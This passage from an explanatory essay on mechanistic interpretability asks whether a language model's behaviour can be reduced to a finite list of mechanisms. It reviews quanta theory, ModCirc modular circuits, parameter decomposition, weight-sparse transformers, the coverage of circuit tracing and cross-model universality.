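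It also assumes that each prediction depends on one unit. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across models of increasing size. For most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, which suggests that most predictions depend on several units. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Learning may instead be gradual, and the sudden improvements they saw on some tokens could be noise.

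This measurement still seems to be the most direct test of the theory on a language model. A later paper, *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), derives a power law from how hard it is for a network to move from one heuristic to a better one, without assuming that units have power-law frequencies. A smooth fall in loss is therefore weak evidence for a list of units with the frequencies assumed above.

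### A vocabulary of circuits

Other researchers have tried to compile a list. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a vocabulary of "modular circuits", small groups of connected parts that a model uses in several tasks. They set five criteria for a good vocabulary:

- **Consistency:** a module does the same thing in different tasks.
- **Locality:** its parts are close together in the network and have similar functions.
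- **Reusability:** it appears in the circuits for many tasks.
- **Composability:** when one module feeds into another, their combined effect is a logical combination of what each does.
- **Globality:** the total number of modules, and the number in any one circuit, stay below fixed limits.

The ModCirc method finds a circuit for each task by taking the ten most important parts in every layer. It looks for groups of parts that appear in at least two circuits and divides these groups into modules. Another language model then describes each module based on the words that activate it most in a set of texts.

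He et al. applied ModCirc to Med-LLaMA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained further on medical text. They built the vocabulary from four tasks, such as naming a disease from its symptoms, and tested it on four others, such as working out whether a patient is still taking a drug. The table compares ModCirc's range of average scores on the test tasks with those from simpler ways of choosing modules.

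| Criterion | ModCirc | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reusability | 0.32–0.37 | 0.05–0.21 |
| Consistency | 0.26–0.40 | 0.24–0.39 |
| Composability | 0.70–1.00 | 0.65–1.00 |

ModCirc's modules reappear in more tasks, but they are no more consistent. By the researchers' definition, a consistency of 0.33 means a module has the same description in only about a third of the tasks, which is weak evidence of a reusable mechanism. The reusability score also rose from about 0.20 to 0.40 as the researchers made the circuits larger by taking more parts from each layer, which we would expect even if the parts were chosen at random.

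In GPT-2 small, He and colleagues built a vocabulary of modules from four ordinary language tasks, then looked in it for two circuits that other researchers had already described. The modules included 23 of the 25 known parts of the circuit for indirect object identification and 7 of the 8 for forming acronyms. That is a good result, but it doesn't count any unrelated parts the modules also contained. Some of the module descriptions are also very vague. ModCirc's description of one module, "extracting and assessing contextual relevance", could apply to most attention heads.

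The limit on the number of modules guarantees a small vocabulary, but none of the five criteria measures how much of Med-LLaMA's behaviour that vocabulary explains, even on medical questions.

### Dividing up the weights

Another approach starts with the model's weights and doesn't require a list of tasks. A layer stores its weights in matrices, and any such matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

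W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece of the matrix measures how far the incoming vector points along one direction, *v*, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, *u*, to the output. A matrix can be divided into such pieces in endless ways. The aim is to find pieces that correspond to the separate things the model does.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method of this kind and tested it on three toy models. The method needed too much computation for large networks, because every part it found was as big as the whole set of weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation by using the simple pieces shown above. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

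The method splits the model's weights into pieces that sum to the original, with as few pieces as possible necessary for any one token. Weakening or removing the other pieces, in any combination, should not change the prediction. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token. During training, the method searches for the most damaging way to weaken or remove the supposedly unnecessary pieces, so that it can't succeed with pieces whose effects happen to cancel out.

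The researchers found about 10,000 pieces in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them, about 2%, at each token. Many have a recognisable role, and the researchers traced how groups of them lead the model to produce "his" or "her", or to close a bracket. By editing the model's weights by hand, the researchers could also change how it predicts emotions.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured coverage by running the model with different sets of pieces. The last column shows how much of the original model's training is needed to reach the same loss.

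| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Necessary pieces, with the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

How good the results in the third and fourth rows look depends on the measure. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. Compared with that baseline, the roughly 205 pieces in the fourth row preserve 97% of the improvement from training. But most of that improvement comes early, when a model learns things like which words are common. The last column gives more weight to later learning, and by that measure the same pieces recover only about 12%. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how much is missing,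 because we would expect a model to learn many of its less common abilities later in training.

For comparison, the researchers cite an earlier result in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They note that such comparisons are uncertain because the models may not be equally efficient. Their own pieces also failed under a long enough search for damaging combinations. After 160 steps, the predictions bore little relation to the original ones.

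Any incomplete list faces a further problem, because the model uses 205 pieces per token. Suppose researchers understood enough pieces to cover 99% of all uses, and the gaps fell at random. The chance that they understood every piece involved in a given prediction would be 0.99²⁰⁵, or about 13%. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because some of the 205 pieces hardly affect the prediction, but it shows that a list can cover most uses and still not fully explain most predictions. However, 10,000 is the number of pieces, and there could be fewer mechanisms, because one mechanism could consist of many pieces and the researchers rarely combined them into larger units.

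### Training models to be simpler

Researchers can train a model to be easier to understand instead of taking an ordinary one apart. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to be zero, so each part connects to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in such a model than in an ordinary one with a similar loss. The circuits could perform the tasks alone, and removing them severely damaged the model's performance.

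*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. It studies two sparse models, one trained on computer code and the other on simple stories, and compares them with an ordinary 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

These results show that a network can predict text reasonably well using parts that are easy to separate, but ordinary models may not be organised this way, since the training pushes this network towards small circuits. The circuits are also for chosen tasks, so they don't measure how much of a model's overall behaviour researchers can explain. Researchers may be able to link sparse models to ordinary ones with "bridges", which are linear maps that convert between the activations of a sparse model and those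 of an existing dense one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of layers from the two models still predicts text well. If they find a mechanism in the sparse model, they could then look for a similar one in the dense model.

### How much does circuit tracing leave out?

Researchers can use circuit tracing on much larger models, but usually on only one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Even a satisfying explanation usually covers only part of the computation for that prompt.

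*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports circuits in models with up to 70 billion parameters. On addition with a remainder, circuits of 49 to 347 features preserved 91% of the models' performance. However, the features left 15% to 20% of the variation in the models' activations unexplained, and the circuits left out attention heads, a serious omission given how much these contribute to copying and binding. The researchers also acknowledge that they used ablation both to find the circuits and to check them, which may make the results look better than they are.

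The unexplained part could include mechanisms that a method can't represent, so it isn't necessarily noise. For example, a method built for MLP blocks ignores attention. It's also unclear whether newer methods leave less out. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces with transcoders, the kind of imitation network used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they trained each method in its usual way, the pieces gave better predictions for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods for the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse when tested in a way that differed from their training.

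### Researchers choose tasks that suit their methods

Patching works best when the answer is a single token, two prompts differ by only a word or two, and the model usually gets the answer right. This favours sums, names and months over writing an essay or judging an argument. He and colleagues had to turn all their tasks, including summarising medical papers, into multiple-choice questions. Choosing the best of three summaries may need quite different mechanisms from writing one.

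Michaud and colleagues sorted only tokens their model predicted correctly and very confidently. Such tokens are very common but contribute little to the average loss, which comes mostly from tokens the model predicts badly. A list of mechanisms based on easy predictions could therefore cover most tokens in a text and still miss much of what separates a strong model from a weak one.

Researchers can reduce this bias by starting from ordinary text, as Dunefsky and colleagues did when they looked for other uses of the countdown heads. Dividing up the weights reduces it further, because the method has to account for whatever the model does on a broad sample of text. Afterwards, researchers still have to choose which behaviours to trace in detail.

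### What counts as one mechanism?

The length of a list also depends on how finely it divides the model. With a larger dictionary, one feature for animals may become separate features for dogs, cats and horses, a problem known as feature splitting. Addition could count as one mechanism, as a handful of circles or as the hundreds of small rules in a bag of heuristics. Components and neurons gave nearly opposite results for consistency and specificity, so we can't assume that a count made at one level holds at another.

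Bushnaq and colleagues report less feature splitting than with transcoders, presumably because unnecessary pieces must be harmless whether they are on or off. If separate pieces for dogs and cats each contained a copy of some computation common to all animals, leaving both on would perform that computation twice and change the output.

Another answer is to prefer the division that gives the shortest complete description of the model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical version of this idea, in which an explanation must match the model's behaviour and be as simple as possible.

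An invented example shows how such a rule can decide between splitting and merging. Suppose ten tasks each use the same three steps. Describing a step takes 100 symbols, and referring to a part already described takes 5. Keeping the steps as separate parts takes 300 symbols for the descriptions and 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 for the references, or 450 in total. Merging them into one part takes 300 + 10 × 5 = 350, so merging is better. Now suppose five of the tasks need only the first two steps. Separate parts then need 25 references, for a total of 300 + 25 × 5 = 425 symbols. Merging would require one part with three steps and another with two, for a total of 300 + 200 + 10 × 5 = 550, so separate parts are better.

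The rule therefore favours reusable parts when tasks combine them in different ways, which is roughly what we want. But the result depends on the language used to describe what a neural network does, and researchers haven't agreed on one, so two of them could follow the rule and produce lists of different lengths.

### Would the list work for another model?

Even a complete list of mechanisms for one model might not apply to another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested this in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), using small networks that learned to combine operations. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two rearrangements in a row always gives the same result as a single one of the 120, which the network had to predict. Mathematicians call such a set of operations a group, and adding hours on a clock is another example.

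The networks solved these problems with the same general algorithm.

1. They converted each operation into a matrix, which is a grid of numbers.
2. They multiplied the two matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined operation.
3. They compared the product with the matrix for every possible answer and gave the best match the highest logit.

On a clock, the matrices are rotations, so this amounts to the Clock algorithm.

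Most groups can be represented by several different sets of matrices, much as numbers can be placed on circles with different periods. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and found the same algorithm in all of them, but the networks learned different sets of matrices. They trained 50 networks on the rearrangements of five objects, changing only the random starting point, and the networks differed in which sets they learned and how many. The networks most often learned two sets, and one of the available sets never appeared.

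Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports a weak form of universality, in which networks follow the same principles, but not a strong form, in which they learn the same features and circuits. A short list of mechanisms could still explain most of what a single model does, but researchers who have explained one model may have to check which version of each mechanism the next model uses. They might not have to start again, though. Chughtai and colleagues suggest there could be a "periodic table" of possible features, from which each network learns a selection.

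There is some evidence of such regularities in language models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined heads that attend to the previous token, a step that induction heads depend on. In Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, these heads developed at similar stages of training whatever the random starting point, with modest differences in timing between model sizes. The similar curves for counting down in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama are another example. Uddin and colleagues compared circuits between pairs of models and found similarity scores from 0.38 to 0.82, with the highest for two Llama models of different sizes.

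These examples involve simple or very common operations, which are useful to many networks. Rarer mechanisms may vary more between models, because a model has fewer examples to learn them from and gains less from finding the best version. If mechanism use follows a power law with a small exponent, these rarer mechanisms would account for much of what a model does.
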